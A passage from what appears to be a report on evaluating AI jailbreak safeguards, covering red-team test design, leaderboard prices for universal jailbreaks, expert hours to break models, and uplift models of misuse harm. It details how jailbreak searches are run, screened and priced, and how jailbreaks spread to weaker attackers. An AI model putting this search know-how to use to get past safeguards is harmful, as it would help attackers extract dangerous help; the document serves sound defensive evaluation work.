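A developer that relied on the program alone would have passed about nine scenarios that people could break. The comparison was not quite fair to the program, which ran once per scenario while many people tried independently. Its results varied widely between runs, so more runs would probably have helped. The program did better than the other two people who attempted all 29 scenarios, so it was a reasonable substitute for some participants but not for the group.

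*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found the opposite pattern on Crucible, a platform where people attack AI systems in set challenges. Participants who used some automation succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Fully automated attempts succeeded in 76.9% of cases and mixed ones in 63.1%. However, participants chose their own methods, and only 3% to 5% of them automated anything. They may already have been better hackers, or may have automated the challenges that suited automation.

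Both comparisons date from 2025, and automated attackers have improved since. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker could run a similar program, so a developer can't dismiss a jailbreak just because a program found it.

A program's failure is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this program, with these settings and this many queries, found nothing. A determined person can notice something odd in a reply, abandon an approach and try an idea that the program's designers never considered. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their program's attacks, and its progress usually leveled off after 100 to 200 queries. The attacker to worry about is probably a person who uses such programs, so the human red team should have them too.

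### A test plan for an OC2-like attacker

Suppose a developer wants to test the claim that a professional hacker who works alone for five weeks, with $10,000 and no inside access, will not find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to a hosted model. Hacking is a convenient domain because RAND describes the OC2 attacker as broadly capable in information security.

| Part of the test | Choice |
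|---|---|
| Red team | Ten security professionals, each working alone, who have all found new jailbreaks for individual requests (J3) |
| Time | 200 hours each over five weeks |
| Money | Up to $10,000 each for accounts, computing power, AI tools and any jailbreaks they can legally buy |
| Equipment | Their own programs and prompt collections, since OC2 attackers start with personal infrastructure |
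| Access | Ordinary customer accounts and the version of the model that the public will use |
| Information | Everything the developer will publish about its safeguards, but no code or internal documents |
| Requests | 20 for practice and 20 that stay secret |
| Attempts | As many prompts as a customer could send, and one formal submission a day |
| Success | One method that gets usable answers to at least 16 of the 20 secret requests, with up to ten tries at each |
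| Pay | $139 an hour, plus $25,000 for everyone who succeeds |

The secret requests test whether a method is reusable, because a red-teamer could tailor a separate trick to each practice request. After a formal submission, the red-teamer learns only whether the method passed. An answer counts as usable if it earns at least half the score that the same model gets without safeguards, which is the threshold in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Human reviewers should check any submission near the pass/fail boundary, because automated judges make mistakes.

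Account bans are awkward to include in the test because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer instead records when it would have closed an account and measures the effect of bans separately.

The developer runs automated attacks for a week before the ten human red-teamers start and fixes what it can, so that their expensive hours go into harder problems. After that, it makes only routine updates to the safeguards. Training the safeguards specifically on the red team's prompts could make them good at stopping these ten people but not much better at stopping anyone else.

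Wages come to 10 × 200 × $139 = $278,000. Expenses could add $100,000, and bonuses another $250,000 if everyone succeeds. The total is at most $628,000, plus the cost of grading and automated attacks. Giving every successful red-teamer a bonus is expensive, but if only the first received one, the other nine might stop trying once they heard that somebody had won.

The developer should commit before the test to accepting a single success as a refutation, because it chose the red team and could have screened out people who were too skilled.

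If all ten fail, a substantial risk could still remain. With 95% confidence, each such attacker's chance of success is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

This assumes that the ten worked independently and were at least as capable as a fair sample of OC2 attackers. To bring the limit below 10%, the developer would need 29 people to try and all fail, which would raise wages alone to about $806,000. Giving the original ten more time would test a more patient attacker, but it would not lower the limit, because the sample would still be ten people.

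The developer can rerun the automated attacks whenever it changes a classifier. It should bring human testers back when it makes a major change to the model or its safeguards, or when attackers get much better tools. It also needs a new test before offering a service with different access, such as looser filters for vetted security researchers.

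## Measuring what a break costs in hours and dollars

A red team's records can show how much effort it took to break a model. Testers usually report hours for human work, and they can report the cost of the prompts for automated attacks. RAND's levels include both a budget and a length of time, so a developer might hope to show that breaking its safeguards takes more money or time than an attacker at a given level has.

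### Four models and the same 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard ranks models by the price of finding a universal jailbreak. For the first edition, in July 2026, Timm and colleagues attacked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through their developers' APIs. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed to make sure they had little legitimate use. The other half state a harmful purpose more openly.

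The models refused nearly all of these requests when nobody used a jailbreak. Over ten tries at each request, Grok 4.5 gave a usable answer to 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

One experienced red-teamer chose all 500 of the expert combinations by hand. Sending these and the 1,000 random combinations with every request to all four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts, so Timm and colleagues dropped weak attacks early:

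| Round | Requests in each domain | Share the attack had to get answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

An attack that passed the third round in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of each one found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
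| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated above $14,000 |

Each average is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

The totals don't show how widely results differed between domains. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but that figure covers jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. Grok also seems to have improved most in biology. Expert guidance led to ten universal biology jailbreaks for its predecessor, Grok 4.3, and none for Grok 4.5.

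Strict grading may explain part of the result for biology. An answer counted only if all three automated graders accepted it. Timm and colleagues compared the graders with human reviewers on 600 answers and found that the graders missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If they missed a third of the successful answers from every biology jailbreak, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67% and fail the third round. The ten successes on Grok 4.3 show that a biology jailbreak could pass, so the graders can't have been that strict with every attack.

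FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer must block the listed techniques well enough that no known or easily discovered combination reliably gets dangerous help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard in July. Other developers already use the necessary defenses and describe them publicly, including filters on requests and answers and monitoring of the model's reasoning. The launch post suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The standard would be a reasonable minimum, though it covers only fixed combinations of known techniques.

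Developers have released newer models since July. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under a single reusable attack. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the red-teaming competition organizer Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, and comparing these figures with the July prices would require knowing what each attempt cost.

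### Working out a price

Dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found gives the average cost per jailbreak in a large search, but an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who works through a pool of candidate attacks in random order. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it gets fewer than 4 answered. Each remaining candidate gets a full test of 103 requests, and the search ends when one passes.

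A standard calculation gives the figure of 103 requests. With that many, an attacker who wants a 75% success rate has an 80% chance of accepting a candidate whose true rate is 85% and a 5% chance of accepting one whose true rate is exactly 75%.

The expected cost is

*c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *R*

where *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that pass the screen, *V* is the size of the pool, and *W* is the number of candidates expected to pass both tests. *R* is a correction for working candidates that are nearly the same.

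Timm and colleagues don't give the average price of an attempt, so the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and the pool has 1,000 candidates, of which 10% pass the screen and 20 would pass both tests. Those 20 are close variants of one another, so *R* is 2.

- Each candidate takes 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average.
- The attacker goes through 1,000 / 20 = 50 candidates, and the correction doubles this to 100.
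- The search takes 17.5 × 100 = 1,750 attempts and costs $175.

An attacker who skipped the screen and gave all 100 candidates the full test would need 10,300 attempts and pay $1,030, so screening first saves most of the money.

The correction for near-duplicates is the least convincing part. Someone drawing at random from this pool would go through about 50 candidates to find one that works, whether or not the 20 working ones resemble each other. Doubling the number makes sense only to allow for attackers whose pool has fewer variants of the idea that works.

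These are the published estimates for the four domains other than biology:

| Model | With the screen | Full test of every candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |

When Timm and colleagues varied the settings, the prices changed but the order of the models did not. For example, with screens of 1 to 30 requests, the median price across domains ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini.

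The ranking of domains by cost is less stable. FAR.AI's launch post prices hacking at $24 on Grok 4.5 and calls it the model's weakest domain. The formula puts the cost at $206, the highest of any domain in which the search found a universal jailbreak. A developer who repaired the cheapest-to-break safeguards first would start with hacking under the post's figure, but leave it until last among these domains under the formula's.

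### What zero successes can support

The search found nothing to count for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a failed search still limits how common working attacks can be. Suppose a share *p* of all candidates would work. The chance that *n* random candidates all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest share that the result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

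*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 failures, at most about 0.3% of candidates work, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would have to test at least 333 on average. Multiplying 333 by the price of testing one candidate gives a lower bound on the average cost.

At the hypothetical price of 10 cents an attempt, 333 full tests of 103 requests would cost about $3,400. If the screen eliminated every failing candidate, the attacker would send only 8 requests for each, and the bound would be about $270.

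The real bound should also depend on screening, but Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for attackers who screen candidates and those who run every test in full. By their formula, the two costs can match only if nearly every candidate passes the screen, which is implausible for models on which no attack succeeded. If hardly any candidates passed, and $14,200 is right for an attacker who runs every test in full, the bound for one who screens would be only 8/103 of that, or about $1,100. The published figure is therefore probably too high for attackers who screen.

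Any such bound applies only to people whose attacks resemble those in the sample. On Grok 4.5, the expert's attacks were universal about twelve times as often as the random ones, although both came from the same list of techniques.

The expert's 500 attacks also failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the same rule, at most 0.6% of such attacks work. But one person chose them all, using similar ideas about what tends to work, so they provide less evidence than 500 independent attempts would. Another expert might have tried combinations that this one left out.

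### The prices beside RAND's budgets

RAND gives an OC1 attacker up to $1,000 and an OC2 attacker up to $10,000. Outside biology, the average price of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is below the OC1 budget if the attacker screens candidates. An attacker may be unlucky, though. If every candidate has the same chance of working, the probability of finding one before the money runs out is roughly

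1 − *e*^(−budget / average cost)

For hacking, an attacker with $1,000 would succeed about 99% of the time against Grok, at an average cost of $206, and about 82% of the time against Gemini, at $581. Neither developer could reasonably claim that its model resists hacking requests from OC1 attackers, at least if those attackers had FAR.AI's software.

The published lower bound of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is above the $10,000 OC2 budget, but it doesn't show that an OC2 attacker would fail, because it is a bound on the average cost of a break. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker with $10,000 would still have about a 50% chance of success. If the bound for an attacker who screens is really nearer $1,100, the July test can't rule out that $10,000 would almost always be enough. The models may well be much stronger than either bound suggests, since both bounds are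 also consistent with the pool containing no working attack.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. An OC2 attacker, with several weeks and only one model to break, would have good reason to use them. A developer could conclude from the July results only that this kind of random search didn't work.

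FAR.AI's price bands don't match RAND's levels. Timm and colleagues call safeguards weak if they cost less than $500 to break, moderate from $500 to $5,000 and strong above that. Safeguards that cost $6,000 to break would count as strong, although an OC2 attacker could afford to break them. A developer who cites one of the bands should also give the price.

### Expert hours

AISI measures how long its own specialists take to break a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, records a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. This matches the rise from ten minutes to seven hours in the talk by Davies, who calls time a "pretty rough metric".

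According to Davies, the ten-minute break used a public attack that the team already knew. Part of the 40-fold increase may therefore come from having to work on a harder attack instead of reusing an old one. For a developer worried about amateurs, blocking the public attack may be the more important improvement, since an amateur could have used it too.

The times also vary with what the tester asks for. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for the biology requests its developer had worked hardest to block, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A single time reported without the domain could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

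*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the American think tank CNAS, gives more recent figures. It reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. It also reports that in January 2026, Anthropic's defenses withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, although testers found narrower ones.

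Weakly protected models take much less time to break. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, through its developer's API. The model refused every direct request, but three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. They took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier version of the model.

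The level-to-hours conversion allowed 24 to 40 hours for OC1, 120 to 200 for OC2 and about 5,000 to 8,500 for OC3. The results compare with it as follows:

| Test | Time | Result | Beside the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 to 150 minutes | Broken by all three attacks | Far below OC1's hours |
| AISI's earlier model | 10 minutes | Broken | Far below OC1's hours |
| AISI's later model | More than 7 hours | Broken | Below OC1's hours |
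| GPT-5.5 | Within 6 hours | Broken | Below OC1's hours |
| Anthropic's January 2026 test | More than 1,700 hours in total | No universal jailbreak | Between OC2 and OC3 |

Every break in the first four rows took few enough hours for an OC1 attacker. Such an attacker could probably break DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since the fastest attack required only finding and pasting a public prompt. But they may not be able to break GPT-5.5 in the hours listed, because AISI's specialists are much more skilled than an OC1 attacker.

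The two measures can also be compared on one model, GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues tested it in the week of June 29 and found no universal jailbreak among their 1,500 attacks, although AISI had found one in April. At the $139 an hour used earlier for red-teamers' pay, AISI's six hours would cost about $830. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness between the two tests, since AISI reports its attacks to developers and helps fix them. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to treat a high price under random search as evidence about specialists.

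Anthropic's 1,700 hours equal the work of eight or nine OC2 attackers for five weeks each, or a fifth to a third of one OC3 operation. Readers can learn little about either attacker from the total unless the developer also reports how the hours were divided. The figure probably comes from the test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which relied partly on self-reported time.

The rule for zero successes also works for hours. If every hour had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, that chance would be at most 3/1,700, or about 0.18%, and the average search would take at least 570 hours. An OC2 attacker has only 200 hours, but would still have up to a 30% chance of success. The rule can't be applied to the 198,000 attempts to get a much stronger result, because a person who is refused usually sends another version of the same idea. Many failed versions of a bad idea are little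 evidence that a good one would fail.

### What dollars and hours leave out

The dollar figures cover the prompts sent to a model but not the software that writes and grades them. Timm and colleagues say their prices apply to an attacker who already has their tools and are only a relative measure of difficulty for everyone else. To copy the search, an attacker without these tools would have to collect the techniques, write programs to combine them, and find a way to recognize usable answers, which is hard without domain knowledge.

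Suppose building the tools takes 120 hours. At $139 an hour, that labor is worth about $16,700, nearly a hundred times the $175 search in the worked example. But the attacker has to build them only once. Attacking a second model of similar strength would cost another $175, and someone who downloaded the tools from a public site wouldn't pay the $16,700. RAND's warning about the price of attacks by states, which reuse their tools, also applies to anyone who has the right software.

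The cost figures also leave out expert wages. The red-teamer who chose 500 attacks by hand raised the share that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 2% to 46%, so an attacker would need to try only two or three candidates instead of more than fifty. That would save at most a few hundred dollars in prompts, enough to pay for two or three hours of the expert's time. Random search may be cheaper against a weak model, but experts are worth their wages against models where random search finds nothing.

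The formula also leaves out account bans. The search in the worked example sends 1,750 prompts, nearly all of them openly dangerous, so the number of accounts an attacker can open might matter more than the price of a prompt.

A measured time or price also depends on luck, especially if it comes from a single break. Suppose the chance of success is the same in every hour. A single break after six hours then gives a 90% confidence interval of 2 to about 117 hours for the true average. If AISI's 40-fold increase compares one break of each model, the real difference could be anything from about twofold to several hundredfold. Times vary less than this when people work methodically, but a second team's time would still be very informative. Many successes give a much narrower range. With 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, sampling error leaves the average price between about $180 and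 $440.

Besides each person's hours and number of prompts, testers could report what the prompts cost, how much time went into building tools, and whether the successful attack was already public. A reader considering a different attacker could then leave out the time and money that attacker wouldn't need to spend.

Even a detailed estimate of how long a break takes can't account for attacks that nobody tried. The month after Anthropic's 1,700-hour result, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which CNAS credits with making jailbreaks easier to find again. A 570-hour estimate from the January test would have applied only to people using the same methods as its participants. The time needed to break the safeguards could have fallen from weeks to hours without any change to the safeguards themselves.

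## Working out how much misuse the measured cost prevents

If a red team finds that a novice would need 50 hours to get past a model's safeguards, the developer still doesn't know how much misuse that prevents. The safeguards may stop almost everyone if only a few people try each year and nearly all give up within a week, but 50 hours is a minor delay if thousands try and some persist for a year. The harm also depends on what attackers could do without the model. Testing against a given attacker level doesn't measure any of these factors.

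Clymer and colleagues convert red-team hours into expected harm with a calculation they call an uplift model. Uplift is the extra harm that attackers cause because the developer released its AI model.

### From hours of jailbreaking to expected harm

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, an imaginary developer has to show that its model adds less than a set amount of expected harm each year. The attackers are the novices described earlier, with less than $30,000 each. A novice who works on an attack for more than two weeks makes a "misuse attempt". Anyone who gives up sooner counts as posing no risk, on the assumption that a novice can't succeed in less time. The calculation leaves out experts, so the developer must argue separately that the model adds little to what they can already do.

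The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that represent the stages of an attack. As red-teamers get past the safeguards, graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). From these scores, the developer plots the requests each red-teamer gets fulfilled over time. The curve may rise slowly and then steeply if the red-teamer finds a reusable method. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

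Experts then estimate another curve, which shows how a novice's chance of success changes with the total time spent on the attempt. They use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to draw one version for novices without the model and one for novices with an unprotected model.

To get the version for the protected model, the developer adds the evasion time. Suppose a novice with the unprotected model would make ten requests in the first 100 hours and have a 2% chance of success by then. If getting those ten answers past the safeguards takes 20 hours, the novice reaches the same 2% after 120 hours. In general,

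*p*_protected(*t* + *E*) = *p*_unprotected(*t*)

where *E* is the time needed to evade the safeguards for all the requests made by hour *t*.

The developer also needs a persistence distribution, which describes how long different novices will keep going. The expected harm per year is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success and *f* is the persistence distribution. The integral is the chance of success averaged over all the novices. The uplift is *R* with the protected model minus *R* without any model. (In the paper's formula for the case without a model, the unprotected curve appears by mistake.)

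### Bans, patches and new jailbreaks

The developer measures the effect of bans separately, as in the OC2 test plan. Whenever it would have banned a red-teamer in the main test, it tells them so and adds hours to their recorded time.

A different red team measures how many hours to add for each lost account by trying to get past the identity checks and open a new one. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. The developer has to repeat this test only when the identity checks change. If a novice needs 20 hours of jailbreaking and loses three accounts, each of which takes 10 hours to replace, getting past the safeguards takes the novice 50 hours in total.

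Converting bans into hours assumes that anyone with enough time can get another account. The lone novice profiled earlier could open only five accounts, and would have to stop at the fifth ban even with months left. For that attacker, the added hours understate the effect of bans.

Patches may need a separate test. If the safeguards are strong, red-teamers find few jailbreaks, so the developer rarely sees how quickly its patches work. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variants of each jailbreak, giving them to different red-teamers and recording how far each one gets.

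After release, the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks and the developer keeps updating the estimate. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. AISI adds that developers may need to revisit the other inputs, since parts of an attack that don't involve AI can also get easier.

If the developer predicts that the risk will exceed its limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their illustrative settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. They acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave this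 problem open.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Novices make 80 attempts a year. With an unprotected model, a novice who spends *t* hours has a (*t* / 2,000)² chance of success, which is 1% after 200 hours and 16% after 800. Without the model, the same work takes twice as long, so the chance is (*t* / 4,000)². The safeguards delay each novice by 50 hours at the start, so someone with 200 hours has only 150 left for the attack itself.

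Half of the novices stop at 100 hours, half of the rest at 200, and half of those still going at 400. The last ten stop at 800.

| Hours spent | Attempts per year | Expected successes without the model | With the unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 800 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
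| Total | 80 | 0.575 | 2.30 | 1.85 |

The unprotected model adds 1.725 successful attacks a year and the protected one adds 1.275, so the safeguards remove about a quarter of the uplift. If each success caused $100 million of damage, the added harm would fall from about $173 million a year to about $128 million.

For novices who stop at 100 hours, the safeguards remove all of the uplift, because they add 50 hours of work and the model saves 50. For those who go on for 800 hours, the model lets them do in 400 hours what would otherwise take 800, so the safeguards would have to add 400 hours to remove all of the uplift. Clymer and colleagues note that experts can sometimes make this comparison without a full calculation, if jailbreaking clearly takes more time than the model saves.

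The answer changes a great deal with the persistence distribution, even though the red-team result stays at 50 hours:

| How long the 80 novices persist | Without the model | With the unprotected model | With safeguards | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stop at 100 hours | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 100% |
| As in the table above | 0.575 | 2.30 | 1.85 | 26% |
| 79 stop at 100 hours and one at 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 30% |

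In the last row, a single novice accounts for 0.60 of the 0.65 expected successes with safeguards. If the developer's limit were one added success a year, the safeguards would fail under the distribution in the middle row and pass under the other two.

### Where the inputs come from

The best available estimate of persistence is in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which studies the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. Righetti estimates that about half of such attackers who persist for any given time would go on to persist for twice that time. On that estimate, 8% of those who put in one month would reach twelve, with a 90% range of 2% to 30%. The evidence includes past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters, with data on diets and gym memberships as a rough check.

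In Righetti's results, too, a few very persistent people account for most of the successes. In the forecasts without new AI help, people who would invest at least a year accounted for 63% of the successes among those with a science degree but no doctorate. A year of full-time work is about 2,080 hours, so 50 hours of jailbreaking would add only 2%. If a model greatly speeds up the work, less persistent people account for more of the successes, and a fixed delay prevents more of them.

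Clymer and colleagues assume the same number of attempts with and without the model. Righetti assumes that more people would try if they knew AI made success more likely, and in one scenario doubles the rate for science graduates. If the protected model in the worked example drew 160 attempts a year instead of 80, it would add 3.125 successes instead of 1.275. A developer that measured the 50 hours perfectly could therefore still be wrong about the number of added successes by more than a factor of two.

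The uncertainty in such estimates is much larger than that. For an AI system without safeguards that coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning, Righetti estimates about 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. A developer would struggle to show that a risk this uncertain is below a precise limit.

Experts have also estimated the effect of safeguards directly. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, then fell to 0.4% if countermeasures were also in place. The countermeasures included jailbreak defenses, closed weights, and screening of customers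 and orders at DNA suppliers, so the survey can't show how much the jailbreak defenses would achieve alone.

Most of the same participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Their judgments can improve with evidence, though. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of the risk converged after they saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's predictions.

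There is more data on hacking, but the important inputs are still guesses. To estimate harm, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each. It sorts people who use AI against other organizations into five tiers adapted from RAND's levels. For a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its unrestricted level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year.

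They describe their attack numbers, success rates and access figures as illustrative assumptions. Checking whether real safeguards reach 1.5% would require data on how often identity checks admit the wrong people and how often attackers evade monitoring. For biology, they consider the evidence too limited to propose any number.

Clymer and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain estimate is generally more helpful than none. They also admit that some of their assumptions are false, but reply that a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. Cautious values make a finding of low risk more convincing, but together they can greatly overstate the risk. If a developer doubled each of five inputs that are multiplied together, the estimate would be 32 times too high, and the developer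 might withhold a model that was safe to release.

Developers can avoid some of this by using ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an approach in which experts give a range for each input, and a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. A developer could then report the share of runs in which the added harm exceeds its limit, and which inputs matter most.

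### Attackers who switch to another model

Clymer and colleagues compare the protected model with a world with no AI assistant available, and they don't discuss attackers who move to another developer's model. Today, an attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards can try a less protected one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) accounts for this by defining uplift as the advantage a well-protected model gives over a weaker one that complies with harmful requests.

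In the version of the worked example where all 80 novices stop at 100 hours, they might also have access to a weaker, unprotected model, with which the work takes 25% longer than with the strong one. In 100 hours with the weaker model, they would get as far as in 80 hours with the strong one. Jailbreaking the strong model would leave them only 50 hours for the work, so they would switch to the weaker one, and the expected number of successes would be 0.13 a year instead of 0.05.

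The developer's protected model adds nothing to the risk, but its safeguards prevent only 0.07 successes a year, about half of the 0.15 they would prevent if there were no other model. The weaker model doesn't change the estimate for attackers with more than 250 hours, because they would do better to spend 50 of those hours jailbreaking the strong model.

The weaker models are only months behind the strongest. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, its *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. In another study listed there, GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per exploit. Attackers may not need the strongest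 model for that kind of harm.

Whether an attacker can switch to another model depends partly on their capability level. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk. But a novice doesn't always have to run the model. The public jailbreak that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked through DeepSeek's API, so a novice who can find the text and paste it in can use that model until DeepSeek blocks the jailbreak.

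Safeguards on the strongest models may therefore mainly delay misuse. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, makes a similar argument about export controls and other measures that make AI capabilities more expensive to acquire. Such measures deter people for whom the capability was barely worth the cost, and they become less effective as that cost falls. Sytsma recommends using the delay to control the other things an attacker needs. Screening DNA orders, for example, hinders an attacker whichever model they use. Clymer and colleagues' formula can represent these controls as a lower chance of success or less damage per attack.

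### What an attacker level can settle before the test

A developer that chose its inputs after seeing the 50-hour result could pick a persistence distribution under which its safeguards pass. Describing the attacker beforehand makes this harder. Experts should estimate the chance of success for someone with the described attacker's skill, and the attacker's money and access determine which accounts and other models the attacker could use.

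The level also limits how long the attacker persists. The conversion used earlier gives an OC1 attacker 24 to 40 hours. That is less than the two full-time weeks Clymer and colleagues require for a misuse attempt, so an OC1 attacker would never make one by their definition. An OC2 attacker has 120 to 200 hours. If OC2 attackers had the same chances of success as the novices in the worked example, safeguards that add 50 hours of work would cut the chance of success for an attacker with 200 hours from 1% to 0.56%.

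A level gives the typical time one attacker spends, so the developer also has to estimate how many attackers there are and how much their persistence varies. The developer can make these estimates separately for each level and then add up the harm, as Anterola and colleagues do with their tiers. Readers can then see whether most of the risk comes from many weak attackers or a few strong ones.

The developer in the worked example could publish its 80 attempts, success curves and first persistence distribution before the test, along with a limit of one added success a year. It could also calculate how long the safeguards must delay each novice, which is about 92 hours if novices work without the model whenever jailbreaking would take longer than the model saves. A red team that jailbroke the model in only 50 hours would then show that the safeguards had failed, and the developer couldn't change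 that result by assuming less persistent attackers.

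## Checking whether weaker attackers can reuse an expert's jailbreak

The worked example adds 50 hours to every novice's attack, which assumes that each novice has to get past the safeguards alone. If one of them found and posted a universal jailbreak, the rest might need only minutes, and the safeguards would remove almost none of the model's uplift.

The main difficulty with using any fixed attacker level is that jailbreaks can be shared. An expert may need weeks to find a jailbreak, which suggests OC2 or above, but once it is public, a novice below OC1 can paste it in. A claim about safeguards therefore has to specify both who could find a jailbreak and who could use it.

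Jailbreaks already pass from experts to weaker attackers. Antipov (2026) reports in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that a hacker turned a jailbreak for Claude into a commercial service for attacks, and that other cybercriminals began testing and spreading the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

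### Testing novices with a ready-made jailbreak

Under the coverage rule, a red team's failure is evidence that weaker attackers would fail too. But a novice who gets a jailbreak from a stranger has a resource that the red team lacked, even if the team was stronger in every other respect. A novice's chance of success is roughly

*n* + *e* × *r* × *u*

where *n* is the chance of finding a jailbreak alone, *e* is the chance that some expert finds one, *r* is the chance that it then reaches the novice before the developer fixes it, and *u* is the chance that the novice can make it work.

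Suppose *n* is 1%, *e* is 60%, *r* is 20% and *u* is 95%. The novice's chance of success is then about 12%, and nearly all of it comes from reusing other people's jailbreaks. If the developer tested only unaided novices, it would measure only the 1%.

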